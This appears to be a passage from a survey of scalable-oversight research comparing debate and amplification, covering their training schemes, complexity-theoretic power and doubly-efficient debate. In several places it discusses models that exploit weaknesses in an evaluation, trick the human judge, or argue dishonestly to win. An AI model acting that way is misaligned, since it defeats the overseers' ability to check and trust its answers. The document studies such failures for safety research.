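In the same thread, Wei Dai gave the example of designing a strong cryptosystem, a method for keeping messages secret. Part of the job is to try to break each candidate design. Wei Dai thought that amplification with supervised learning would need an overseer who knew how to split "break this cryptosystem" into useful subquestions. The overseer would apparently have to be an expert in breaking codes, and even an expert would be limited to known methods unless amplification could somehow help invent new ones. With debate, or with amplification that uses reinforcement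 learning, the overseer would only have to recognise a successful attack, which seems much easier.

Like the holiday question, this one suits a short debate. Alice proposes a design, Bob presents an attack on it, and the judge checks whether the attack works. The judge sees only that one attack, though Bob may have searched through an enormous number of possible attacks to find it.

Christiano did not accept that the overseer had to be an expert. Supervised amplification can copy reinforcement learning directly, he replied, at roughly the same computational cost. To solve any task $X$, the person asks the model to:

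- solve $X$;
- solve $X$ again;
- generate a random candidate solution;
- evaluate the three proposals, so that the person can take the best one.

This split requires no knowledge of codes, and its first two subquestions are no easier than the original question. It still improves the model because the team returns the best of several attempts, and the model then learns to do as well in a single attempt.

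Even without the random candidate, a model that finds a working attack in 1% of attempts could improve quickly. If the attempts are independent and the evaluation is reliable, the better of two attempts fails only when both fail, so the team succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. If the model then copies the team perfectly, its own success rate becomes 2%, and the next round roughly doubles it again. After $k$ rounds the failure rate is $0.99^{2^k}$, so the success rate is 47% after six rounds and 92% after eight. Real training would be slower, because no model copies perfectly. The random candidate matters most at the start, when the model may have no successes to build on.

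The example shows that "supervised learning" is a weaker restriction than it sounds. Every training step copies an answer that a person approved, yet the loop as a whole searches for whatever passes the evaluation, just as reinforcement learning does, and will find attempts that exploit any weakness in it. Christiano acknowledged that this way of splitting the task is "dangerous in the same way that RL is dangerous".

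He wanted a different split that solved the task without this kind of search. He did not offer one, though he did not see why an expert codebreaker should be needed to find it. He also accepted that trial and error is the only viable strategy for some problems. For those problems, amplification would have to make the attempts safe, perhaps by controlling how the model generates them or how the person evaluates them.

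His reply therefore answers Wei Dai on capability, since a non-expert overseer can achieve whatever reinforcement learning would, but it leaves the question of safety open. Amplification was supposed to be safer because a person understands and approves each step of the reasoning, and in this split the person approves only the result.

### Training on both signals

Developers could also run the two procedures together, as Evan Hubinger proposed in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). Training a model by amplification can include a second objective based on reinforcement learning. Debate provides such an objective, because every debate has a winner.

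The debaters in this proposal are copies of the amplified model $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, a person who can consult $M$, rather than copies of $M$ alone. For the holiday question, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. The developers choose a question, such as where to go on holiday.
2. The amplified model gives an argument, including what it takes the answer to be. The person might ask $M$ about climates and flight prices, for instance, and then argue for Alaska.
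3. The procedure records the argument, along with a trace of how the amplified model produced it. Later speakers can inspect the trace with transparency tools, which are methods for examining what happens inside a model.
4. The amplified model considers whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer. If it is not, the debate returns to step 2 and the other side speaks, perhaps for Bali.
5. When the debate stops, the amplified model decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful. That side wins.
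6. The developers train $M$ on the result.

The person does not have to take part every time. A partly random rule can determine whether a call to the amplified model is worth the effort, and if it isn't, $M$ answers alone.

Step 6 trains $M$ on three signals. The first is a debate reward that depends on which side won. The second is an imitation loss, which measures how far $M$'s answers were from the amplified model's answers to the same questions, including whether to stop and who won. The third is a penalty for catastrophic behaviour, which the amplified model estimates by looking for situations in which $M$ would behave badly.

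Hubinger suggested several ways to combine the debate reward with the imitation loss. The simplest is a weighted sum,

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{imitation}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{debate}},$$

where $L_{\text{debate}}$ is low when $M$ wins its debates. Alternatively, developers could maximise the debate reward while keeping the imitation loss below some limit, or count good imitation as part of the reward.

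The weight $\lambda$ is one setting that moves the procedure between amplification and debate. If developers gradually raise it to 1, the debate reward shrinks to zero, leaving pure imitative amplification, whose limit is HCH. If they lower it to 0, only the debate reward remains. Hubinger calls this gradual change "annealing".

The other setting is the length of the debate. If the amplified model always accepts the first argument, there is no opponent to beat and the procedure is just imitative amplification. The longer the debates are, the more the procedure resembles pure debate. Hubinger liked this because the procedure could adjust itself, as debates should stop early when amplification gives good answers and go on when it doesn't.

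The two signals could also make up for each other's weaknesses. Wins and losses provide sparse feedback, as the prime debate showed, while the imitation loss provides feedback on every answer. The debate reward, in turn, can favour arguments that the person would not have thought of. Hubinger's later *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds that learning to win through a person forces $M$ to present information in a way people can use, which might make $M$ easier to oversee. The same training could also encourage $M$ to trick the person, since $M$ is rewarded for changing what the person does.

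A commenter on the original post doubted that the procedure would produce debates. With a weak $M$, the amplified model might never be satisfied and the debate might never stop. And if there is a right answer that would convince the judge, the model earns a reward for giving it on both odd and even turns. Training might then produce two sides that agree instead of looking for flaws in each other's arguments.

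### The trouble with winning through somebody else

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal for a newsletter on alignment research, had a more basic objection. The argument for debate depends on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Self-play is supposed to lead the debaters to an equilibrium in which they tell the truth. Shah did not see why Hubinger's procedure would reach it. Hubinger replied that the game was still zero-sum and still used self-play, at least when developers annealed towards debate. Shah answered that people help to produce the arguments, and people do not act as if they are playing a zero-sum game.

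He illustrated the problem with rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a model advises a person who dislikes paper and plays rock instead a third of the times they are told to play paper. The model should then recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The person turns a third of the paper recommendations into rock, so they end up playing each move a third of the time.

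The person ends up playing the equilibrium strategy, but the model has instead learned to give whatever advice gets this particular person to make the right moves. If people distort arguments in a similar way, a model that wins debates through them might learn to tell them things other than its honest view. Shah was therefore unsure whether the reasons for optimism about debate carried over to the hybrid.

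He suggested two possible replies himself. Anyone trustworthy enough to take part in amplification or debate might make the team more capable than the model alone, in which case these distortions would not be a problem. Or it might be enough for the team to give true and useful arguments, whatever the model says to the person. But Shah noted that this could conflict with training the model to imitate the team, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The debate reward favours recommending paper 50% of the time, while the imitation loss favours recommending it 33% of the time, to match how often the person plays it.

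Hubinger agreed that this was roughly his view. He mostly wanted the process to end as amplification, so he was not very worried if the debate equilibrium changed. In most cases, he expected the model and the amplified model to become nearly the same by the end of training. Developers who annealed towards debate could then recover the usual equilibrium.

We can test this reply by following Shah's example through several rounds of pure imitation. The model starts by recommending each move a third of the time. The person plays paper only 22% of the time, so the model learns to recommend it that often. The person then plays it 15% of the time, and the model copies that too. After five rounds, paper is down to about 4%, and it eventually disappears, leaving rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The model and the team then agree perfectly, because no paper recommendations are left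 to distort, but an opponent who always plays paper wins two games out of three.

So agreement between the model and the team does not guarantee that either has reached the equilibrium. In this example, training on the reward corrects for the person's bias, while training on imitation builds it into the model. Hubinger did qualify the claim with "in most cases", and the person in the example is unusually unhelpful because they only ever distort the model's advice. The problem would not arise with someone who used the model to notice their own dislike of paper, which would fit Shah's first reply. In his overview, Hubinger recommends annealing towards imitation in most cases because he considers HCH easier to understand than whatever behaviour wins a game, but he adds that HCH's safety is likely to depend heavily on the people in it.

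## What each procedure could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues had another reason to call debate and amplification approximately equivalent. If a fast computer program replaces the person in each procedure and training works perfectly, both procedures can answer the same very large class of questions, known as PSPACE. In 2020, Hubinger showed that amplification can also reach a class called EXP, which is probably larger. This difference comes from how long each procedure is allowed to run, not from whether the copies cooperate or compete.

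### Six classes of problem

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the questions get longer. A problem here is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?" asked of every number. The size $n$ of a question is the number of symbols needed to write it down. Work grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$, and exponentially if it grows like $2^n$. For a question of size 100, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

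| Class | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| P | Problems that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps |
| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in a polynomial number of steps |
| PSPACE | Problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | Problems that a program can solve in an exponential number of steps |
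| NEXP | Problems where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in an exponential number of steps |
| R | Problems that some program always solves eventually, with no limit on time or memory (the "decidable" problems) |

Fitting a school's exams into ten time slots without a clash is a problem in NP. Finding a timetable may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one.

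Each class in the table contains the one above it. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXP, though most complexity theorists expect that they do. We do know that P is smaller than EXP. Even R excludes some problems that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop.

### From one statement to many

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$ and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. They then ask how much $H$ can decide as the debate gets longer.

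With no debaters, $H$ must answer the question $q$ alone, so it can only solve problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model trained on a person's answers can outperform that person only by avoiding their random slips.

If one agent can make a statement $x$, then $H$ only has to check it. The answer to $q$ is "yes" if

$$\exists x\; H(q, x),$$

which means "there is an $x$ that $H$ accepts". This gives NP, and Irving and colleagues compare it to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person rates work that they could not have done.

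An opponent's reply $y$ adds a second condition:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y).$$

Here $\forall y$ means "for all $y$", so the first agent needs a statement that wins against every possible reply. The two-statement holiday debate has this form, because Alice wins if there is a destination that the judge prefers to every alternative Bob could name.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". Debates with a fixed number of statements correspond to a class in the polynomial hierarchy, which starts at P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

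### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues take this last step from a textbook theorem. We can see why it holds by combining the alternating conditions with the halving method from the prime-counting debate.

One example problem is to decide whether a row of 100 lights will ever go dark from a given starting pattern. A fixed rule turns each pattern into the next, and once all the lights are off, they stay off.

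There are $2^{100}$ possible patterns. A pattern that comes up twice will keep coming up forever, so if the row goes dark at all, it does so within $2^{100}$ steps. A program could run the rule that many times while storing only the current pattern and the step count. It would need very little memory, but at a billion steps a second it would take about 40 trillion years.

In a debate, suppose Alice claims that the row will be dark after $2^{100}$ steps. She has to state the pattern at the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Write $R_k(A, B)$ for the claim that pattern $A$ turns into pattern $B$ in $2^k$ steps. Then

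$$R_k(A, B) \iff \exists M\; \big[\, R_{k-1}(A, M) \text{ and } R_{k-1}(M, B) \,\big].$$

Alice makes the "there is" choice by supplying the midpoint $M$. The "and" is a "for all" over the two halves, since both must be true, so Bob chooses between them. After 100 rounds, they disagree about a single step, and the judge applies the rule once to see who is right.

As in the prime count, Bob can always find a false half to dispute if Alice's claim is false, but he can never find one if she states the true patterns. The judge reads 100 patterns of 100 lights each, or 10,000 lights in all, plus Bob's 100 choices.

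The same argument covers every problem in PSPACE. For a program that uses $s$ bits of memory, the bits take the place of the lights. We can write the program so that every "yes" ends in the same memory state, which takes the place of the dark row. The program has at most $2^s$ memory states, so the debate needs about $s$ rounds with about $s$ bits in each. Since $s$ grows polynomially with the size of the question, so does the amount the judge reads.

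This way of halving a computation is much older than debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer used it to study machines that alternate between "there is" and "for all" choices. They proved that, in polynomial time, these machines can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Ordinary debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, as Barnes and colleagues explain in a footnote. A program can work out who wins under optimal play by backtracking through every possible debate. It only has to store the debate it is currently trying, and no debate is longer than what the judge can read.

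The theorem allows a different judge for each problem. For example, the judge in the lights debate already knows the rule for the lights. The theorem also assumes optimal play. Hubinger pointed out that without this assumption debate reaches only NP, because the judge would have to verify the answer from what the debaters had shown.

### The same class without an opponent

PSPACE can also be defined as the class of problems that a program can solve by recursion of polynomial depth, which means that the decomposition tree has a polynomial number of levels. Irving and colleagues match this definition to amplification.

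Amplification can split the lights question in half, as it did the permutation task. One copy works out the pattern after $2^{99}$ steps and another continues from there, so no debater needs to claim a midpoint for an opponent to dispute. The tree has 100 levels and $2^{100}$ leaves, but each copy only passes on a pattern or applies the rule once.

Recursion of polynomial depth can't take amplification beyond PSPACE either, as long as the questions stay polynomial in length. A program could evaluate the tree one branch at a time, keeping only the answer from each finished branch. It would store only the notes along one path, which has at most 100 levels in this example.

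Chandra and colleagues also described their alternating machines in a way that looks much like HCH. When a machine has several possible next steps, it can start a separate process for each one. Each process runs independently and returns "yes" or "no" to its parent. At a "there is" choice, the parent returns "yes" if at least one answer is "yes". At a "for all" choice, it returns "yes" only if every answer is "yes". The same computation can therefore be seen as a game between two players or as a tree of processes that return answers to their parents.

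### Hubinger's comparison

In July 2020, Hubinger extended this kind of analysis to several other proposals. He assumed that the person, $H$, can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, that models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that $H$ can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, $H$ has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. $H$ has to trust that the model is optimal but need not be able to verify its answers.

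For amplification, a model is optimal if it answers every question exactly as $H$ would with the model's help. Hubinger's first proof used this definition to show that amplification accesses PSPACE. He imagined a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a long tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a small number of internal states. At each step, a fixed rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head.

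The question given to $H$ contains the whole tape. $H$ carries out one step of the machine and asks the model what will happen from there. This continues until the machine stops with a "yes" or a "no". $H$ must read the whole tape, so the machine can use only a polynomial number of cells, which is why this proof gives PSPACE.

Six days later, Hubinger published a stronger result, that amplification accesses EXP.

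### How amplification reaches EXP

A machine that runs for an exponential number of steps can fill an exponential number of tape cells, far too many to write out in one question. In Hubinger's second construction, the person therefore asks only about individual cells at particular times.

- **After $i$ steps, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?** The person asks the same question about step $i - 1$, and also asks what was in the cells just to the left and right of the head at that time. Then they apply the machine's rule once.
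- **After $i$ steps, what symbol is $j$ cells from the head?** The person asks for the state and the symbol under the head after $i - 1$ steps, which tells them how the head moved. They then ask what was in the same cell one step earlier. If the head was on that cell, the answer is whatever the machine wrote there.
- **What was the state, or the symbol in some cell, after 0 steps?** The person already knows how the machine starts, so they answer directly.

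Suppose that after one step the machine is in state B with its head on a blank cell, and the cell to the left holds a 1. The rule for state B on a blank cell is to write a 1, move left and enter state A. So after two steps the machine is in state A with its head on a 1. The cell to the right of the head now holds the 1 that the machine just wrote.

To answer the original question, the person works out an upper limit on the number of steps the machine can take and asks for its state at that step. A machine that has stopped stays in its final state, so the answer is the same even if the machine stopped earlier.

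We can prove by induction that an optimal model gets all of this right. Its answers about step 0 are correct because the person gives them directly. If its answers about step $i - 1$ are correct, the person applies the rule to correct information and gets the right answers about step $i$. An optimal model gives the same answers as the person, so it is right about step $i$ too.

The construction works because large numbers are short to write. The number $2^{100}$ has only 31 digits, so a person can ask about step $2^{100}$, or about a cell that many places away. The head moves at most one cell per step, so no question has to mention a distance larger than the number of steps. But if the machine could run for longer than exponential time, the step numbers might be too long to read.

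For a machine that runs for 1,000 steps, the tree behind these answers contains more than $2^{1{,}000}$ questions. Only about a million of them are distinct, because the same questions recur on different branches, so a trained model has far fewer answers to learn than the tree has nodes.

The depth of the tree is harder to avoid. Each question about step $i$ depends on questions about step $i - 1$, so a machine that runs for $2^{100}$ steps needs a tree with $2^{100}$ levels. If each round of training adds one level, as in the amplification loop, training would take $2^{100}$ rounds. The lights question would take only 100 rounds, because each level splits it in half.

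Hubinger's earlier PSPACE proof also used one level of recursion per step of the machine. It already allowed exponential depth, but each person asked only one subquestion, which had to contain the machine's whole tape.

The EXP result also holds when the model is trained by reward instead of imitation. In the version Hubinger considered, the reward depends on how close the model's answer is to the one the person would give with the model's help. An optimal model gives exactly that answer, so the same construction works.

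### Pointers and cross-examination

Amplification can decide even more problems if questions and answers may contain pointers, which are short references to longer text. That text can contain more pointers, so a person can work with a tape of any length while reading only the part near the head. Hubinger showed that amplification then accesses R, since the person can carry out one step of any machine and pass on pointers to the updated tape. The model must not be able to change what a pointer refers to. HCH with pointers is known as strong HCH, and HCH without them as weak HCH.

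Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The extra power comes from being able to argue about something too long for the judge to read. Suppose a liar describes a computation whose memory is too large to write out in the debate. They can describe the memory at the halfway point only vaguely. Exponentially many precise versions of it may fit the first half of the computation, and exponentially many may fit the second, even if none fits both. The challenger cannot ask enough questions to find out which half is wrong. With cross-examination, the challenger can ask an earlier copy of the liar for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the answers are inconsistent, the challenger can show the judge the contradiction. Otherwise, the answers commit the liar to one exact history of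 the computation, and the challenger can pursue the faulty step.

Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, yet the opponent is also a copy of the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must choose the same move but cannot agree on one in secret. Without an equilibrium, it is unclear what training should converge to.

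Hubinger's results, together with those for debate, give this list:

| Procedure | Largest class shown |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person who works alone | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification without pointers | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification with pointers | R |

The list is not a reliable ranking. Hubinger described all his results as lower bounds, so a procedure might be able to do more than its entry suggests. He also wrote that he was reasonably confident in his proofs but was not a complexity theorist. Each entry also depends on what the procedure is allowed to do. Debate is below amplification in one pair of rows and above it in another, depending on whether cross-examination is allowed.

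### Closing the gap between PSPACE and EXP

The PSPACE theorem for debate allows a polynomial number of statements, while Hubinger's EXP proof for amplification allows a tree of exponential depth. To compare the two procedures fairly, we have to give them the same limit.

Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit solve exactly the problems in EXP. The equivalent debate can run for an exponential number of rounds, but the judge only has to remember a small amount at any moment.

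Their proof works backwards through a computation, one cell at a time, much like Hubinger's construction. It treats the machine's state as an extra symbol on the tape, next to the cell under the head. Four neighbouring symbols at one step then determine each symbol at the next. As a debate, it would go like this:

1. Alice claims that a certain position on the tape holds a certain symbol after $t$ steps. Her first claim is that the machine has reached its "yes" state.
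2. She states the four symbols that determined it one step earlier.
3. The judge checks that the machine's rule turns those four symbols into the one she claimed. If it does not, she loses.
4. Bob picks one of the four to dispute, and they repeat the process for step $t - 1$.
5. When they reach step 0, the judge compares the disputed symbol with the starting tape.

If Alice's first claim was false, Bob can keep her defending a false claim all the way to step 0, by the same induction as in the prime-counting debate. A computation of $2^{100}$ steps may need $2^{100}$ rounds, but the judge only has to track the step number, the position and one symbol.

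No one person could judge that many rounds, but a series of judges could each handle one round and pass those three items to the next judge, much as HCH spreads its work over many people.

Developers wouldn't have to run the whole debate either. They could train a model to predict which debater would win from any claim, using one round of debate and the model's own predictions for the four claims that might follow. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that a model learn to predict how debates on subquestions would end. A perfect predictor would be right about exponentially long debates that nobody had held, just as an optimal amplified model is right about trees that nobody has built.

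With the same limits, the two procedures reach the same classes:

| Length of debate, or depth of tree | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Exponential | EXP | EXP |

If every question, and everything a judge has to remember between rounds, stays polynomial in length, and there are no pointers or cross-examination, then amplification cannot decide problems outside EXP, provided every branch of the tree eventually ends. There are only exponentially many questions of polynomial length, so a program could list them all in a table and fill in each answer once the answers to its subquestions were available. Chandra and colleagues use a similar table to show that their machines cannot go beyond EXP.

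Length has the same effect in board games. Irving and colleagues give Go with a limited number of turns as an example of a problem in PSPACE. Chandra and colleagues mention other two-player games, equally adversarial, for which determining who has a winning strategy requires exponential time.

Pointers also give amplification no advantage over debate in principle. Chandra and colleagues found that with no limits on time or memory, alternating machines accept exactly the same problems as ordinary ones. A debate with trustworthy pointers and no limit on length could follow any ordinary computation step by step, so it should also be able to decide every problem in R.

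The polynomial row matters more for training. No one can run an exponentially long debate or an exponentially deep amplification tree, and learning to predict their results one level at a time could take exponentially many rounds of training.

### Does it matter if no machine can reach the equilibrium?

In the discussion of Hubinger's results, one commenter thought they might actually be bad news for these proposals. The argument went roughly as follows:

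1. We cannot build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate and amplification would solve problems outside P.
3. So we cannot build machines that reach these equilibria.
4. Existing arguments that debate and amplification are safe are about what happens at equilibrium.
5. So those arguments do not show that the machines we could build would be safe.

The first premise is too strong if taken literally. Ordinary computers often solve problems outside P when the questions are small enough. Being outside P only means that the work eventually grows too fast as the questions get larger. The second premise also assumes that P differs from PSPACE, which is widely believed but unproven.

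Shah objected that the argument takes the complexity classes too literally. In the analogy, P stands for what the human judge can do unaided. The first premise then becomes "we cannot build physical machines that solve problems the judge cannot solve", which is much less plausible. Shah thought the proofs were useful because they show how a procedure can turn a weak ability to judge into a much stronger ability to answer questions.

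Shah also pointed out that P is a poor description of what people can do. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is a standard hard problem in NP, but he could do it for any formula with fewer than ten clauses. He could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the question, whereas people have fixed limits on time and memory.

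Another commenter made a related point using wind turbines. Suppose nobody has written a good program for estimating a turbine design's efficiency, and an AI system invents one. The problem may already have been in P. The AI system was useful because it found a method that people had not found, not because it could solve problems outside P.

The commenter who raised the objection was not persuaded that Hubinger had meant his assumptions as an analogy. Hubinger replied that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that it was reasonable to read them as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that arguments about equilibrium do not automatically apply to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad for the proposals. He thought it meant that researchers also needed guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

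Shah's reply defeats the first premise, but the conclusion still follows if real training will not produce optimal play on some of the questions we care about. In the lights debate, an honest debater has to know what the row will look like after $2^{99}$ steps. Unless the rule has a shortcut, no computer can find that out. If neither debater knows, the proof that Bob can find the false half doesn't help us predict who will win. Later researchers on debate therefore look for honest strategies that a real system would have enough compute to carry out.

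From the start, Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the theorem to show that the system's limits could come from how capable the models are and how well developers can train them, rather than from the weakness of the judge. They also noted that the theorem assumes a limited judge who never makes mistakes, which is not true of any human judge.

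Shah compared these proofs to proofs that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will find the best strategy given unlimited time and a large enough model. Real systems never meet those conditions, but he had more confidence in an algorithm that started from such a proof and was then adapted for practical use. He found the original debate proof more convincing than Hubinger's, because debaters who narrow a disagreement are doing what the proof describes. He did not expect any of these systems to work by simulating Turing machines.

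There is good reason not to count the EXP result as an advantage for amplification. In its proof, people look up single cells on an imaginary tape, which doesn't show how to split a question about a holiday or a contract. The halving argument is closer to how people might use either procedure, and it works for both.

Researchers are still looking for results of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute funds theoretical work on alignment, and its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for both formal guarantees and impossibility results for methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. One question on the agenda is under what conditions these methods have desirable equilibria.

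## What each procedure demands of the judge and the honest system

In the lights debate, the judge applies a rule once, but an honest debater has to know what the row looks like after $2^{99}$ steps. A procedure can therefore be cheap for people and still impossible for the AI system that is supposed to tell the truth in it. To compare debate with amplification, we need to keep three costs apart:

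- the number of human judgements per question;
- the computation an honest system needs to work out and defend the right answer;
- the computation it needs to beat a dishonest opponent, who may have far more computing power.

The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues limits only the judge's computation. The honest debater is allowed to simulate exponentially many steps or search through every possible solution, which a real model cannot do. If the honest strategy takes more computation than the model has, self-play will train it towards the best strategy it can carry out, which may be dishonest.

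### A plan that consults people

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put a limit on the honest debater too. They start from a plan in ordinary language that would answer the question in $T$ steps, some of which are mechanical and others of which require human judgement. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

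One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgement.

A debater consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say, based on its training, and it may lie about its prediction. The judge consults the oracle by asking actual people. Only the judge's questions require human judgements, so they determine how much human work each training debate needs.

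A debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater does little more work than the plan requires and the judge does much less. The honest debater must still be more likely to win than an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### Checking one step

In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. The debate then has three steps, using the cross-examination rule so that the judge can read selected parts of the record:

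1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down the result of all $T$ steps, including every human judgement she predicts.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if it calls for a judgement. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. Bob can find it by carrying out the plan himself and looking for the first entry where his record differs from hers. If the review covers 400 studies and Alice has misjudged one, a person only has to assess that one.

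Another version uses the halving method without cross-examination. Bob reruns at most $T$ steps in the first round, $T/2$ in the second and so on, for a total of less than $2T$. The judge has more to read in this version, because each midpoint includes everything the plan holds in memory.

The table gives the exact bounds. $S$ is the amount of memory the plan uses, $l$ is the length of a question put to a person, and $K$ measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human answers. $O(\cdot)$ means "at most some constant times".

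| Type of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Varying answers, cross-examination | $O(K^2 T \log T)$ | $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

These bounds don't make the lights debate feasible, because the honest debater still has to do at least $T$ work, and $T$ is $2^{100}$ there. The theorems help with plans that a model could carry out but a person would not have time to check. They also require a record that people could have checked in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when a powerful system reaches an answer without such a record.

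If nobody supplies a plan, Alice can propose one and justify it. Checking the justification becomes part of the work Bob can dispute, and the human judgements stay within the same bounds.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that gives each answer with some probability, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person each time. The plan must give the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The protocol is the one from the coin-toss example: at each step of the plan, Alice states the probability of a "yes", and the debaters' random numbers decide the entry. The full version sets $d$ to $150K$, rounded up, and uses it to settle disputes:

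1. At each step, Bob makes his own estimate of the probability. If it differs from Alice's by at least $1/(2d)$, he stops the debate.
2. If Bob has stopped the debate, the judge collects $192\,d^2 \ln 100$ answers to the disputed question. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's figure by at least $1/(4d)$, and otherwise Alice wins.
3. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides who wins, and nobody has to consult a person.

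Suppose Alice excludes a caffeine study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, she wins as long as the share who find one is close enough to three quarters, without having to show that the study is flawed.

The sensitivity condition compares the real oracle $O$ with any other oracle $O'$. If $M$ is the plan and $x$ the question, then for every $x$

$$\big|P[M^{O}(x)=1] - P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| < K \max_z \big|P[O(z)=1] - P[O'(z)=1]\big|,$$

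where 1 means "yes" and $z$ ranges over everything the plan might ask a person. An average over many people barely moves if each person's chance of saying "yes" shifts slightly. Whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is far more fragile, since one changed answer reverses it. Every plan meets the condition if $K$ is about as large as $T$, but that is too large to save any work.

The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 99%.

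A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With $K = 1$, the formula in step 2 requires about 20 million answers to a single disputed question, and with $K = 10$ about 2 billion. The constants in the formula come from a proof, and a version that the researchers checked with the proof-checking program Lean uses different ones. The theorem shows that the number of judgements need not rise with the length of the plan, but it does not show that judging a stochastic debate would be practical.

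### Could one model and some spot checks do the same?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, properly motivated to compete, one of which tells the truth. They ask whether a judge could save as much human effort by questioning a single model.

With only one model, the judge cannot always verify a result by checking just some of the judgements behind it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model method works for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

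A single model can be enough when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements are wrong. The judge then needs only a constant multiple of $1/\varepsilon$ random checks. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a lying model has to falsify more than 1% of the judgements to change the result, and 300 checks would catch a false one about 95% of the time. The protocols also stop the model from changing its record after it learns which entries the judge will check.

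Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single bad clause that would ruin a 1,000-clause contract. In a debate with fixed answers, Bob, the second debater, can point the judge straight to that clause. A second debater therefore saves the most human effort when one error would ruin the result, provided that he can find the error.

### When Bob cannot redo the work

If Alice's work consists of a whole decomposition tree, Bob cannot simply repeat it. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could settle a tree of $q^d$ leaves with one human judgement, but would still take $O(q^d)$ time, which they call infeasible in most cases.

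One debate protocol lets Bob choose which of Alice's subclaims to dispute without knowing which ones are false. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false subclaim would be enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she loses if it is.

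Li and colleagues use $\rho$ for the maximum sensitivity the rules allow. Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of following a false claim at each level, and at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of reaching a false leaf after $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of 99 papers each, the tree has 970,299 leaves, but one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, and each would need at most one judgement at a leaf.

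They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box. If every part of an argument must be true, $\rho$ equals $q$, so the bound is as large as the whole tree. Alice can therefore use this shortcut only if she can find an argument that still holds despite some mistakes.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by debate query complexity, the number of bits of the input and the debate that the judge must read. The minimum is $\log_2 n$ bits for an input of $n$ bits. They prove that the judge needs at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits if a circuit of $s$ simple logic operations can compute the answer.

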